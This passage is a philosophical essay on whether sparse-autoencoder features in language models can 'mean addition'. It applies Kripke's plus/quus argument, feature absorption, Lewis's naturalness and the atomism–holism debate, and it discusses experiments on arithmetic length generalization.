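A language model is somewhere between the calculator and the fallen object, since people built it but nobody designed its features. Training might play the designer's role. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on an argument by Mollo and Millière that internal states acquire functions through a history of selection, and that training is a form of selection. If training selected a state for representing the Golden Gate Bridge, activating it for something else is an error.

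This does give mistakes a source, but I doubt it is the right one for "addition".

The training text contained finitely many sums, so training would have equally favoured any other function that matches addition on all of them. Training also rewards predicting the text, so when the text is a pupil's homework, the correct prediction can be a wrong sum. An SAE feature comes from a second training run, which rewards sparse reconstruction. Failing to fire on "total" could count as success in that run, because feature absorption lowers the loss.

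Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are not drunk or exhausted. The encyclopedia objects that these conditions would have to rule out every one of the infinitely many rival functions, which seems impossible without assuming that the person means addition. A model's arithmetic errors are even harder to exclude this way, because they occur on ordinary prompts without any interference.

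The remaining possible source of the standard is people. Kripke's own answer was that a community's practice of correcting its members makes an answer right or wrong. Whoever labels a feature "addition" takes the standard from arithmetic, and by that standard the feature's failure to activate on "total" is a mistake. This way of talking is fine as long as nobody thinks the standard was found in the activations.

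### Simpler by what standard?

Most people's first reaction to quus is that plus is simpler. The philosopher David Lewis defended a version of this in 1983, arguing that all cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, so addition is the more natural thing to mean, and a good interpreter prefers natural meanings. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "+" without inferring it from simplicity. This objection has little force for features, because researchers do infer what a feature means from evidence, and Haiku's own account of how it adds was wrong.

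An exact standard exists for some functions on lists. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions* (the first author is Owen Lewis, not David), ask why someone who has seen [2, 3] become [3, 2] should expect [2, 4, 3] to become [3, 4, 2], and not, say, to stay as it is. They impose two conditions:

- Replacing elements before applying the function gives the same result as replacing them afterwards.
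- Removing elements before applying the function gives the same result as removing them afterwards.

The first condition requires every list of two different elements to come out reversed. If the 4 is removed from [2, 4, 3], the output must be [3, 2], so 3 comes before 2. Removing the 3 instead must give [4, 2], so 4 comes before 2, and removing the 2 must give [3, 4], so 3 comes before 4. Only [3, 4, 2] satisfies all three orderings, and the same reasoning works for lists of any length.

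A similar condition for addition would be that raising either number by 1 always raises the result by 1. Together with 0 + 0 = 0, this fixes every sum of whole numbers. Quus violates it, since 56 quus 56 is 112 and 57 quus 56 is 5. But a sceptic can ask why this condition is the right one, and Lewis and colleagues concede that their own conditions face the same regress. Researchers could also check only finitely many of a model's answers against the condition.

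SAE features raise a more practical worry. The sparsity penalty is itself a standard of simplicity, and it sometimes favours content that people would call less natural, such as "function definitions, except tests", which is rather like quus.

### A Kripkean test of language models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher turned Kripke's challenge into a set of experiments. In one, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. They fine-tuned a second version on the same task, but gave it extra number embeddings, built from waves whose periods are powers of ten, and extra training to make its activations reflect the structure of numbers. They then used a linear probe to read the last digit of the sum from the activation just before the answer.

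| | Ordinary training | With number embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the sum's last digit (guessing = 10%) | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Correct sums, up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct sums, 16–17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Correct sums, 18–19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The last digit became easy to read, but the model still failed almost completely on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training. The probe used only numbers below 1,000, so it doesn't show that the last digit was readable in the long sums the model got wrong. Barman and colleagues also caution that testing on longer numbers measures two things at once, how well the model represents the numerals and how well it applies the procedure. Another of their results suggests that representation matters a good deal. When they gave Qwen3-0.6B position markers that line up the digits of the two numbers, its accuracy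 three or four digits beyond training rose from 0% to 34.2%, although the markers contain no information about carrying.

In another experiment, they gave models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote a correct series of steps for only 24 of those. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a 0 for each digit of the result, so its steps led to 100000, and then it gave the correct answer, 96460. These are open models of modest size, running without extended reasoning, so the lengths at which they fail are weak evidence of where the strongest current systems would fail.

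Barman and colleagues say the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse on longer sums, which seems too strong. Kripke's argument applies just as well to someone who never gets a sum wrong, so it predicts no failures. The collapse is ordinary evidence that these models do not add numbers of every length. A feature label such as "the sum ends in 5" therefore needs a stated range of numbers, because a feature can fit the label perfectly on three-digit numbers in a model that can't do longer sums.

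### Atomism and holism

So far, we have treated a feature as having a meaning by itself. Philosophers call the same view about words atomism, which holds that each word has its meaning independently of all the others. The opposing view, holism, holds that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions. Language models look holistic at first sight, since a word's list of numbers matters mainly because of how close it is to other words' lists.

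Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether SAE features challenge this picture. Perhaps "king" means what it does because it combines features such as "royal" and "masculine", not because it lies near "queen". Grindrod rejects one argument for this view, that features must be parts of a word's meaning because adding them up rebuilds the activation. If you printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, you could reuse the same columns to rebuild many words, but no column would be a piece of meaning.

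The features don't look much like basic meanings either. An early SAE has four main features for "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*. They respond to forms of "grow", to "-ing" endings, to words that lead to "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body, and the "grow" feature contributes the most. Feature absorption also counts against the idea that features are basic meanings. Grindrod concludes that a dictionary of separately labelled directions looks more like atomism than like a set of building blocks, and that holism survives if we treat features as further points in the same network of similarities as words.

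This requires that features be countable, because a network needs separate nodes. Grindrod argues that there is no meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". That is plausible for salt, but less so for numbers. "The sum is near 94" lies between "the sum is near 92" and "the sum is near 96", and is as meaningful as either. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", may be continuous, and rough size seems to be continuous too.

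Grindrod's case rests on what features respond to and how similar they are. The effects of features provide a harder test for atomism. Suppose that features A and B each have strength 0 or 1, and a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5). If both are active, the neuron's output is 0.5, and removing A lowers it to 0. If B is inactive, the output is 0 with or without A. A's effect on the neuron therefore depends on B. Haiku's 4 + 5 feature is a similar case, since it has two opposing effects in (4 + 5) * 3.

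An atomist could reasonably reply that the 4 + 5 feature might mean the same thing everywhere while other features determine what happens to the result, just as "not" has one meaning although its effect on a sentence depends on the other words in it. This fits the evidence about what activates such features, since Haiku's lookup features respond to the same pairs of digits in plain sums, tables and citations.

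Absorption is harder for the atomist to explain away. If the dictionary were retrained without its feature for test functions, the feature for function definitions might well cover tests too. So a feature's responses can depend on which other features exist. This dependence is a property of the dictionary and not necessarily of the model, but the labels describe the dictionary's features.

Holism also offers some help with mistakes. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against an atomistic dispositionalism, which ties the meaning of "+" to a single disposition, and that a version based on all of a person's dispositions can survive them. On that version, how Smith subtracts might help settle what Smith means in saying that 19 + 19 is 28. If Smith subtracts in the usual way, 28 − 19 gives 9 and not 19, so Smith has a reason to withdraw the answer, and the 28 was a slip by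 someone who means addition. But if Smith also never borrows, 28 − 19 gives 19, the answers are consistent, and "addition without carrying" begins to look like the better description. A single feature has no such pattern of checking and correcting, and only the whole model could have one.

### "Means addition" as shorthand

Burgess's account of functionalism includes two adding machines, a mechanical one that carries the 1 by turning a gear and an electronic one that carries it by sending a pulse. "This gear carries the 1" is true, and easy to test by removing the gear, after which 19 + 19 may come out as 28. But the gear carries the 1 only as part of that machine, not when it sits alone on a workbench.

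"This feature means addition" can be true in the same way, as shorthand for a longer claim. The longer claim is that, in a given model and dictionary and over a stated range of texts, the feature is active where the text calls for adding, later parts of the model use it to produce sums, and the label's author counts departures from arithmetic as errors. Any part of this claim could turn out false, even if we set sceptical arguments aside. For the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the evidence supports only the narrower label "this function adds".

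Under the longer claim, a group can also have the role, such as the 28 adding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Two models could both have a feature that marks addition even if the two directions have nothing in common, just as the gear and the pulse both carry the 1.
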